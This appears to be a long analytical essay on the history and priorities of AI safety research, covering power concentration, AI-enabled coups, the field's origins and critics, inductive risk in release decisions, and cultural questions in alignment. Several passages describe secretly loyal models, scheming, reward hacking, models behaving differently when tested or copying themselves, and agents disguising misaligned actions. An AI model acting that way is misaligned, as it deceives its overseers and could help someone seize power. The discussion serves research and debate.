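Suppose that t is 40% and m is 10%. These numbers are invented, but they make the pattern easy to see. The table gives the benefit, in percentage points of total risk, of halving either danger:

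| Chance of steering (s) | Benefit of halving t | Benefit of halving m |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2 | 4.5 |

If there is an even chance that people can steer a superintelligence, research that halves the chance of an AI takeover does four times as much good as research that halves the chance of a power grab. But if steering it is likely to work, the power-grab research does more than twice as much good as the takeover research. Someone who thought in 2004 that nobody had any idea how to steer a superintelligence could therefore sensibly put misalignment first, but by the same reasoning, they should reconsider as alignment improved.

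The defence has weaknesses even for a pessimist, because it assumes that people can deal with power concentration later, after they have learned to align AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues against this "all or nothing" view, in which humanity either fails at alignment and loses everything or succeeds and lets aligned AI solve its other problems. For example, agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Slow institutions might also not have time to change if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade.

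Yudkowsky similarly warned in his own essay that a project could fail just as easily on the last step as on the first, and that most successful revolutions go on to wreak havoc because they fail at "being nice". That is a reason for at least a few people to start on the last step early.

### How alignment can help a would-be dictator

The model also shows how progress on alignment can increase the risk of human power grabs. If s rises from 50% to 90%, the total risk falls from 25% to 13%, but the part that comes from human power grabs rises from 5% to 9%. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this trade-off in detail. They argue that a person who wants to rule with AI needs a system that reliably carries out long plans on her behalf, and that alignment research aims to produce such systems.

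Developers could in theory avoid the trade-off by choosing a broad enough alignment target, but alignment techniques work for whoever controls the model. A system aligned with everyone, unlike one aligned with a single company, would give weight to people outside the company and refuse to help subjugate them. However, a company can train a model on preference data that favours harmless answers, and the next owner can retrain it on data that favours obedience. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the Anthropic researchers who introduced constitutional AI, in which one model gives feedback on another, admitted that their method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

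Alignment also comes in degrees, which weakens the claim that steering must come first. A system might follow orders well enough to help someone carry out a single catastrophic act but still be unreliable enough to turn on humanity later. Partial alignment would then add the danger of misuse without removing the danger of AI takeover. A coup might even lead to an AI takeover, because the plotters would have to give AI systems weapons and authority while removing the people who could have overseen those systems.

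80,000 Hours suggests that someone planning a power grab might hold back for fear that a misaligned AI could turn on them. Solving misalignment would remove that deterrent.

Researchers still have reason to work on alignment, because in the model better steering lowers the total risk whenever t is greater than m. Some measures, such as searching models for hidden goals, reduce both dangers. Slowing the race between developers would also help by giving everyone more time for checks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusions speculative and looked at only a few techniques. They suspect that researchers rarely noticed the trade-off because they studied each risk apart from its social context. If they are right, researchers' training had more to do with missing the trade-off than the field's gender balance or geography did.

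### Trust, employers and influence

The founders may also have worried less about powerful people because they expected to be among them, or at least to trust them. Yudkowsky's essay describes a plan in which his side would raise the money, recruit people and launch a superintelligence before anyone else did. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Someone who expects careful, decent people to build it will naturally worry more that they will make mistakes than that they will have bad motives.

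The texts support only a mild version of this explanation. Yudkowsky did not trust programmers, himself included, to choose humanity's future. But he proposed to check them through their professional ethics and the machine's design, rather than through courts, legislatures or voters. He treated the abuse of power as a problem that good engineers could solve through design.

Ties to AI companies are another possible explanation. Someone who works at such a company, or hopes to, has a reason not to study how its chief executive might take over a country. 80,000 Hours lists six organisations that have researched the problem or taken an interest in it, and none is a major AI developer. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky had settled on their priorities years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The field also neglected takeovers by presidents and generals, which loyalty to an employer would explain less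 well.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, offers a broader explanation of the AI safety community's behaviour. He calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its own power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants, and tries to control how AI systems get their values. Safety advocates also helped found three leading AI companies.

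He says this is because members of the community judge actions by their results, feel unusually responsible for the outcome, and often believe that the rest of the world will act too late. Another reason he gives is their focus on elites with similar motivations, which he attributes partly to a founder effect (the lasting influence of a field's first members).

Ngo doesn't claim that this caused the neglect of power concentration, but the link is easy to imagine. People who feel that they must make sure AI goes well may think the solution is to give power to careful people. There are respectable arguments for this, since a single developer would have no rivals to race against and fewer people would have access to dangerous systems. But the evidence is thin, because Ngo lists examples without measuring how the community compares with other advocacy groups, and he acknowledges that all such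 groups need some power to get anything done. He also recommends work on ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated, so at least one insider considered the same facts and saw concentration as a problem.

Concern for the far future is another reason misalignment ranked above power concentration. In 2026 a member of the effective altruism movement asked on its online forum why people who care most about the far future had become less focused on extinction. The traditional case for that focus, which the member found fairly clear, is that extinction is permanent, whereas dictators die, regimes fall, and most attempts to influence the distant future fail.

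MacAskill replied that most AI takeovers would probably leave some humans alive, and that AI would settle space after nearly all of them. On this view, takeover and dictatorship raise the same question of who will control the future. Commenters disputed his claim about survival, but the exchange shows how much the ranking can depend on moral and factual assumptions unrelated to a researcher's sex or nationality.

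### The change since 2025

The turning point was a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about it in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of a podcast that many alignment researchers listen to.

Davidson starts with how coups work without AI. He draws on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that most soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince each soldier that the others have already joined them, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. If nobody objects, soldiers start to side with the plotters. Very small forces can succeed this way, such as the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967.

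A new ruler still needs people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with it. With AI soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need people's cooperation. He suggests it might be legal under current law to program military robots to obey only the head of state.

An AI company could also make its systems secretly loyal to its leaders, and those systems might pass that loyalty on to later models and then to military systems. If 10% of a country's military systems were secretly loyal to those leaders and the other 90% were programmed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough for a coup.

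The report gave technical researchers something familiar to work on. Davidson wants them to study a contest between an attacker who hides a loyalty in a model and a defender who tries to find it. They could vary what each side can see or change, such as whether the attacker can add training examples and whether the defender can inspect them. Existing methods may not work, because a human attacker can learn how the company tests its models and train the AI to pass. According to Davidson, many people had worked on accidental misalignment but very few on deliberately hidden loyalties. He also prefers to call this work "system integrity", because talk of coups sounds like an accusation. Future counts of research on power concentration may therefore miss some of it.

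Opinion within the movement appears to have shifted quickly. In February 2026 MacAskill surveyed people at a summit on existential risk, and 16 replied. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned, power-seeking AI second, and biological risk fifth.

MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. He asked respondents where they would send one highly capable person who could work on anything. An extra person usually does more good on a neglected problem, so respondents could rank power concentration first while still thinking that misalignment was the greater danger. 80,000 Hours continued to rate AI takeover as its top problem.

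### What demography can still explain

Many of the people behind this change were already insiders. Davidson had worked on how fast AI capabilities might grow before he began studying coups. He told Filan that he posts nearly all his research on LessWrong and that his employer, Forethought, hopes to be seen as a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. Hadshar co-wrote the report on coups and then the guide for 80,000 Hours. MacAskill had helped start effective altruism.

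This weakens the case for a strong demographic explanation, because the researchers who changed topic kept the same gender, nationality and education. The field was growing fast, and newcomers may have encouraged the shift, but insiders wrote the best-known work.

The forum post suggests that several things did change. Alignment began to look more promising, partly because language models turned out to understand human requests fairly well. AI progress was gradual enough for ambitious people to see what was coming, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. The author also thought American institutions had weakened. Under the model above, the first change alone would justify moving some effort towards power concentration.

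The author also listed less flattering explanations. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made the struggle for control of AI more vivid, and American politics became more divided. Power concentration is also an easier cause to share with allies who find extinction far-fetched. People may have changed their minds because of the mood around them, and the author admitted worrying about having done the same.

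A weaker demographic explanation is still possible, which is that people's backgrounds affect how readily they notice a risk. Filan began the interview by saying he was lucky to have lived in countries without recent coups and that "I don't really think about them". Davidson then used Venezuela to show how a healthy democracy can become a dictatorship. A researcher who had grown up there might have taken the subject seriously without that explanation or a crisis in Washington, and a field with more such people might have started work on it years earlier.

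However, an unbiased researcher might also have waited for signs of democratic decline in the United States before studying power concentration. A coup there would matter far more for the control of advanced AI than one in a country with no leading AI companies, so those signs were relevant evidence as well as a personal shock. The timing of the shift is therefore consistent with both bias and a reasonable response to evidence. It would help to know whether researchers who had lived under authoritarian rule took up the topic before their colleagues did.

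## Whether an unusual community was needed to notice the danger

AI safety researchers were slow to take up power concentration, but they began worrying about misalignment long before most computer scientists did. Some defenders of the field credit its unusual early members, arguing that only people who enjoyed strange ideas and had no academic reputation to protect would have spent the early 2000s thinking about machines nobody knew how to build. Without them, on this view, other people would have taken up the risk years later or never.

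### From a mailing list to a research field

The community grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to change human nature, for example by ending ageing or copying minds onto computers. In the late 1980s Max More started a libertarian version called Extropianism, which had its own mailing list. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, one early member remembers finding the list in the late 1990s and is "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved". Cryonics means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

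Yudkowsky was an active Extropian. According to *Timeline of the rationality community*, he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was 17. The singularity is a hoped-for or feared moment when self-improving machines make the future impossible to predict. On 1 January 2000 he sent a plan for reaching it to the Extropians' mailing list and two others. Five weeks later the first message appeared on SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a new list for the most extreme ideas. Yudkowsky thought most people couldn't reason clearly about technology too many shock levels beyond what they knew.

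Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute that July to build safe advanced AI. Around the same time, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute's later name), he came to see that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily follow human morals. Bostrom, who had also posted on the Extropian list, brought the subject into academic philosophy and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009.

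Researchers with more conventional careers then joined. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation whose record fills 62 pages. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei didn't work in the technology industry at the time. In 2016, about 16 years after the Singularity Institute was founded, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave ordinary computer scientists a research agenda they could use. A year later he and his co-author Paul Christiano made up OpenAI's technical safety team.

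### The traits said to matter

The most obvious of these traits is a tolerance for strange conclusions, since SL4 existed to discuss ideas that other people found too shocking. Its members also liked abstract argument and took it unusually seriously. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* cites studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel, who found that professional ethicists mostly ignore their own theories outside the classroom. Brennan thinks rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of the conclusions they reach. They also worry about going too far, and they call refusing to follow an argument any further "getting off the crazy train."

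Concern for the far future gave this community a reason to work on a danger that seemed remote. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion would save 10⁴⁰ lives on average, far more than anyone could save through ordinary charity. But Brennan notes that people who worry about AI generally expect the danger to arrive well before 2100. Someone who thinks AI may kill her children has reason to work on the problem even if she gives no weight to the far future.

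Distance from academic careers may have mattered more. Silva describes a community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terms and sources. Yudkowsky had no degree and did not have to satisfy a tenure committee. A young computer scientist who spent five years writing about superintelligence in the early 2000s might not have found another job. Isolation can also keep an unpopular idea alive, as in Zollman's model. Bostrom is a partial exception because he held university posts throughout, but philosophers have more freedom than most academics to work on problems that may never arise.

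Sex, race and nationality are not among these traits. An English-language mailing list that people found through technology websites in the 1990s was likely to attract mostly Western men, but that was a side effect of how the members met. The argument is a case for an eccentric founding group, but it is no reason to think the group would have noticed less if half its members had been women.

### People who noticed without the community

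Well-known scientists had described the danger decades before an AI safety community formed. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described something close to the modern definition of misalignment when he warned that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine that surpassed people at everything could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

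Early scientists did notice the danger, so the strong version of the claim, that nobody else would have noticed, is false. But they did not build a field. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Yudkowsky founded his institute thirty years after that proposal. *Timeline of AI safety* lists only scattered commentary by scientists and technologists between 1950 and 2000. Turing, Wiener and Good had other work to do, and they lacked colleagues who would keep returning to the question.

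Many mainstream researchers came to share the worry, but much later. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, began warning the public in 2023, soon after chatbots became popular. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

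These converts would be better evidence that the field would have arisen anyway if they had reached their views independently. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's complaint that Bengio's essay on "rogue AI" prominently cited Bostrom. Most of the people surveyed could also have come across the community's arguments by 2024. But the timing suggests that the new AI systems were also a major reason people changed their minds. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments had been available for twenty years, and Hinton and Bengio started campaigning only when AI systems improved.

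The most plausible version of the claim is therefore that the community started work on the danger earlier than the mainstream would have, perhaps by two decades, although machine-learning research on the problem took off only in the last seven years or so of that period. But the community may also have brought the danger closer, which would make its early start less valuable. According to *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* by the philosopher Émile Torres, the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky co-founded, helped the founders of DeepMind get their first funding from the investor Peter Thiel.

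### Odd communities that were wrong

The community looks wiser in hindsight than its traits alone would justify. The L5 Society, founded in the United States in 1975, also contained technically minded people who cared about the long-term future and didn't mind sounding strange. They expected to live in giant space colonies, and their slogan was "L5 in '95". No one has built such a colony. The Extropians were keen on cryonics, and nobody has yet revived a frozen person. Their belief that AI would become very capable has held up much better, but it was one of many ideas they backed.

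Suppose 50 communities with the same traits each become convinced of a different neglected danger, and only one danger is real. Historians will write about the community that was right and praise its open-mindedness, although only 2% of the communities with those traits were right. Society might still benefit from having all 50 if the real danger was serious enough and everyone else would have missed it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that people can be justified in discussing a very high-impact risk even if they think it very improbable. This is a reason to tolerate eccentric groups and check their claims rather than assume they are right.

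Not everyone accepts that this community was right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It notes that if its objections hold, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes.

### The eugenics charge

Gebru and Torres trace the same history and reach a much darker conclusion. In a 2024 paper they group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a vision of people merging with technology and spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the values behind the race to build human-level AI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that the movement's racism, sexism and ableism survive among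 the people running the race. It also argues that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

Torres laid out much of the evidence in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In the 1990s Bostrom used a racial slur in an email to the Extropian list and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He has since apologised for the email and repudiated it, though Torres objects that he didn't retract the claim about intelligence. In his work on existential risk, Bostrom also listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children and make humanity "less brainy but more fertile".

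Critics who think extinction is the wrong worry also argue from social position. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports the view that members of an elite focus on extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone else first. Gebru and Torres object on engineering grounds, arguing in an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society that engineers can test the safety of a system built for a specific job but can't properly test that of an undefined, all-purpose one.

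Brennan replies that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should elect their leaders, but they don't have the same politics. Someone can worry about AI without wanting to become a digital mind. Brennan also thinks the main disagreement is factual, because anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will prioritise it, whatever they think about the far future. Torres answers that the movements are distinct but share one vision, a "posthuman" civilisation spread across the stars, and that their members exaggerate small differences. Torres also says nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One commenter guessed that under 20% were, even among tech company employees, but neither Torres nor the commenter offered a survey.

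AI safety does have roots among the Extropians, but that history can't settle whether misaligned AI is dangerous. Wiener and Turing reached the same worry without the Extropians, so it doesn't depend on the Extropians' other beliefs. The history is better evidence about who joins the field, since a Black student who found Bostrom's email in the archive would have had a good reason to study something else. The history may also have affected the research agenda through the idea that losing humanity's "potential" is an existential catastrophe. People who think that potential lies in trillions of digital minds will count different events as catastrophes than people who don't.

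### Utilitarians at AI companies

In a more recent attack from inside AI safety, Hendrycks (2026) argued in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarian views at AI companies could lead to the extinction the field was meant to prevent. If the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and AI systems could be far happier and more numerous than people, then a universe full of blissful machines might be better than one that keeps room for humans. A utilitarian could be dangerous even without wanting extinction, because she might accept some risk of it for a large enough gain. For example, if voters decided to keep AI under human control permanently, an employee who thought this would deprive trillions of future minds of happiness might release a system able to take over.

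Hendrycks cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect machines to be morally better than us, and one in twenty because they expect machines to be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists marriages, a shared house and jobs that connect effective altruists to Anthropic, and says people from the movement also lead alignment work at OpenAI and DeepMind. He wants the government eventually to block their influence, and recommends that AI systems follow "Eigenism", a theory in which people care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are to them.

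This evidence is weak. Critch's figures are one person's estimates, and whom someone married doesn't show what risks she would take with everyone's lives. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Torres cites a more direct statement from Yudkowsky, who once said he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. But Yudkowsky doesn't work at an AI company and wants the companies to stop.

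The replies to Hendrycks in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* are brief but make some good points. One reader said effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about extinction, and that a utilitarian may doubt that AI systems can be happy at all. This reader also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartial concern for everyone because he dislikes where it leads, as slave owners might have done. Another found that Eigenism gives the family dog about 75% as much moral weight as all strangers from other cultures combined. A third pointed out that anyone who wants a universe of happy machines still has to solve alignment, since a misaligned AI would pursue some other goal. That gives utilitarians a reason to do safety research, but no reason to keep humans in charge once that research succeeds.

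### Finding a risk and studying it

If Hendrycks is right to worry, the habit he worries about also helped the community find the risk. Following an argument to a strange conclusion is useful when the conclusion is that someone should look into a problem, because a mistake wastes little more than a few people's time. It is much more dangerous when the conclusion is to release the system, so the people who make such decisions need colleagues who will tell them to stop following the argument.

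Studying a risk also requires evidence that the people who first noticed it didn't have. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes how Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their contemporaries reasoned about AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value, as many AI researchers did at the time. They had few alternatives because there were no advanced systems to examine. Researchers can now test real models and find out where the rational-agent picture fails. People who joined the field because the original argument convinced them may be slow to look for such failures. The field's narrow boundaries can make this worse, since normative work that challenges its assumptions often falls outside them, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe.

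The field's history suggests that noticing a danger and studying it suit different people. Outsiders kept raising the danger of AI for more than a decade, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, who asked practical questions such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase. The early neglect of power concentration also shows that being first to notice one danger doesn't make a group good at ranking the others.

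A funder who accepted this could give small grants to eccentric groups working on dangers that nobody else takes seriously, though most of those dangers will probably turn out to be false alarms. For a danger as well known as misalignment, she would do better to fund sceptics and people trained in other fields. A fellowship that chose applicants because they already agreed with Yudkowsky would achieve little, because the risk has already been discovered and its recruits would be too convinced to find the mistakes in the argument.

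## Whether technical alignment problems are the same in every culture

The early AI safety community was unusual, but the problems it found may be the same for everyone. If an AI model hides information from researchers in San Francisco, it also hides it from researchers in Nairobi. If a training method makes a model behave well only on familiar questions, it will fail on unfamiliar ones whoever runs the test. People who make this argument can still want members from more countries, for fairness or for talent, but they don't expect new members to find different answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, similarly observes that leading AI scientists in both Silicon Valley and Shanghai don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful.

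The defence works well for interpretability. A model that answers multiplication problems correctly might be multiplying or looking up memorised answers, and both explanations could predict the same outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the steps inside the model. Researchers can check this by measuring the model's internal activity, and their politics or religion won't change the measurements.

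### Gabriel's two problems

Other questions in alignment are less clear-cut. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates the technical problem of making AI systems reliably follow a set of values from the normative problem of choosing those values. The defence covers at most the technical problem. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, also questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that researchers could solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people want later.

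Gabriel's main objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. This resembles utilitarianism, with reward in place of well-being. It fits less well with rights, which rule out some acts however much good they would do. Suppose developers subtract 10 points whenever an assistant lies. The assistant still gets more reward by lying whenever a lie earns more than 10 points. The developers could raise the penalty, but they would have to guess how much any lie might earn and describe every kind of lie in advance. Gabriel concludes that the methods developers use to build AI systems may influence which values they can give those systems.

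Part of this argument is out of date. Gabriel thought Kantian ethics would be hard to build into an AI system because the system would have to understand reasons, which few systems could do in 2020. Today's language models discuss reasons at length. Developers can also reward a system for how it acts, not just for the outcome, so rewards can in principle express almost any moral view.

A more practical version of his point still holds. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) says that data for some alignment targets cost more or are less reliable than data for others, which affects which methods are feasible. A company can record in a second which of two answers a user prefers, but it might need months to learn whether the preferred answer was good for her. If researchers perfect only the methods that use the cheaper data, they make one target much easier to choose. *Understanding the Process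 of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, acknowledges that separating the two problems is convenient for a single paper but warns that doing so obscures how they interact.

### Where values enter

Research involves choosing a problem, defining its terms, judging the evidence and applying the result. Values clearly affect the choice of problem. An interpretability team could look for hidden goals in a model, or for signs that the model infers users' ethnicity from their spelling and gives some of them worse advice. Both questions have definite answers, but which one the team studies depends partly on what it considers important.

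Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, explains that even the traditional ideal of value-free science lets non-scientific values influence which topics scientists choose, though not how they assess evidence. So even if technical problems are the same for everyone, a field with a narrow membership could still pick the wrong topics.

Some definitions depend on values more than others. Interpretability requires relatively few value judgments, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's faithfulness over a particular range of inputs, and someone has to choose that range. An explanation that fits how a model handles English might not fit how it handles Swahili.

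Reward hacking depends on values more directly, because what counts as a hack depends on what the designers intended. Gabriel gives the example of an AI system that earned a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. Most people would call this a hack because they know what a race is for. A delivery company's scheduling system might meet its punctuality target by giving riders so little time that they run red lights. The riders would say the system had gone wrong, but a manager who cared only about punctuality might be satisfied.

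Harmlessness training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, depends on values most of all. When someone asks how to end a pregnancy, some raters see a request for health care and others see a request for help with a killing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), by researchers at Google, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, which can reduce a complicated, culturally specific idea to a choice between two answers. The researchers also worry that as developers replace human raters with AI judges, people will have fewer ways to contest the values in a model.

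Values matter again when people apply the results. A tool that finds where a model stores its knowledge of a subject could help a developer remove instructions for making nerve gas, or a censor remove the history of a massacre. A method that prevents reward hacking makes AI more useful to anyone who uses it, including people planning a coup. Harmlessness training reduces whatever its developers have labelled harmful. Even if all three techniques worked equally well in every country, people would still disagree about whether they had made the world safer.

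### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments even when they judge evidence. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

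Take the decision to release an AI model. Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, B the loss from withholding a safe model, and H the harm from releasing an unsafe one. The expected cost of releasing the model is p × H, and the expected cost of withholding it is (1 − p) × B. Releasing it is better when:

p < B / (B + H)

If B is 1 and H is 9, the developer should release the model only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 10%. If H is 99, the limit is 1%.

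Suppose two teams both start out thinking that a model is 50% likely to be unsafe. They run a series of independent tests that a safe model always passes and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. The teams agree about the results and the probabilities, and both set B at 1, but they disagree about how bad a disaster would be:

| Tests passed | Chance the model is unsafe | Team with H = 9 | Team with H = 99 |
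|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | Withhold | Withhold |
| 2 | 3.8% | Release | Withhold |
| 3 | 0.8% | Release | Release |

After two tests, the teams make opposite decisions, though neither has misread the evidence. Their backgrounds could matter because B and H depend on whose gains and losses each team counts. A developer's staff may think first of the model's useful applications. Someone from a country with few hospitals might put a higher figure on the harm from an epidemic that the model helped to start.

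One objection is that scientists should report the probability, here 3.8%, and let other people decide. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, which already requires the scientist to decide how sure to be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey still held that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities, not to accept hypotheses, and Isaac Levi argued that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act. Dressel notes that many specialists now reject value-free science, but questions whether inductive risk refutes it in principle. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, concedes that critics found faults in Rudner's argument and defends a revised version for scientists who advise policymakers.

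The two teams should publish the 3.8%, so that people with other values can apply their own limits. But real safety tests rarely produce such a clear number, because someone first has to decide which of a model's odd replies count as deception. *Inductive Risk* discusses the work of the philosopher Heather Douglas, who thinks scientists should weigh the consequences of error when they make such decisions, but may not accept a result because they would like it to be true.

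*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for "very conservative inference" in AI safety because the field aims to prevent disasters. Such caution is sensible when researchers want to claim that a model is safe, but it can also make people quick to believe that a model is dangerous. A researcher who counts every ambiguous reply as scheming will miss few real cases and lead readers to think scheming is more common than it is.

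The philosopher Helen Longino suggests a way to catch such mistakes. In her account, objectivity belongs to communities rather than individuals. Members of an objective community can criticise one another's assumptions in public, share standards for judging the criticism, change their minds in response to it, and treat one another as intellectual equals. An assumption that everybody shares may never be challenged, so a community needs members with different views. If everyone who reads a model's replies expects to find scheming, for example, they may not ask whether the model was playing a role. On this account, a field has reason to vary its membership even if every member is honest and careful. However, a newcomer will help only if she doubts the shared assumption and her colleagues listen to her.

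### One philosophical tradition

Since 2020 the cognitive scientist Tan Zhi-Xuan has argued that alignment research draws on a narrow range of philosophy. Researchers tend to model people as driven by rewards, treat rationality as maximising expected value, and judge actions by their outcomes. Zhi-Xuan suspects that these habits come partly from the success of deep learning and partly from economics, computer science and effective altruism.

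*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind the dominant approach: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people try to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should follow the preferences of one or more people. It proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

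Confucian philosophy offers one alternative to starting from preferences. On one interpretation, norms and rituals are valuable in themselves, and people learn what to value by taking part in them. Suppose a guest turns down food twice because good manners require it. A system that learned only from her choices would conclude that she wasn't hungry, while one that had learned the norm would offer a third time. Zhi-Xuan also thinks Buddhist philosophy could help with the technical puzzle of what should happen to an AI system's goals when it starts to represent the world differently. Some Buddhists hold that there is no single correct way to divide the world into things, so people should choose the way that best relieves suffering.

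Some alignment researchers reply that they only need a way to make a system carry out a particular task as its user meant it, which takes common sense rather than a theory of what is good. Zhi-Xuan answers that common sense includes many social and moral norms, so learning it may be just as hard. But children learn common sense without a theory of ethics, and language models have since learned a lot about manners from text.

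Zhi-Xuan also thought the field focused too heavily on deep learning. Critics answered that a small field should study whichever kind of AI is most likely to succeed, and deep learning's success since then has supported their view. They also doubted that old texts could solve such specific problems, and Zhi-Xuan's Confucian and Buddhist examples were proposals for research rather than results.

Researchers from outside Asia can also question the focus on preferences. Zhi-Xuan found a similar account of norms in the work of the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A philosopher from Michigan might be more likely to think of such an account than a computer scientist from Beijing who had studied only decision theory.

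### The same problems in China

If technical problems are the same everywhere, researchers in different countries should study many of the same ones, and Chinese researchers largely do. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI. Its count for April 2026 was 57, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

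The podcast host Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes Chinese papers that closely match Western ones, including some on models that copy themselves or behave differently during tests. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports Chinese studies of agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety and disguise misaligned actions as legitimate.

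In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. Its findings resembled those of Western labs, according to Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. This supports the view that the results don't depend on who does the research, at least when researchers ask similar questions.

Chinese and Western researchers choose the same problems, but this is weaker evidence because Chinese researchers follow Western work closely. At the launch of a safety centre at Tsinghua University, speakers credited Western groups such as Apollo Research and METR as inspiration and showed their logos. One large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reports daily on American safety debates.

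The Cognitive Revolution offers one possible case of independent discovery. Labenz saw a Chinese presentation about confining a model's dangerous abilities to parts that developers could switch off. The American company AE Studio had just published a similar method with Anthropic. But that method built on a paper from October 2024, so the Chinese team could have started from it too.

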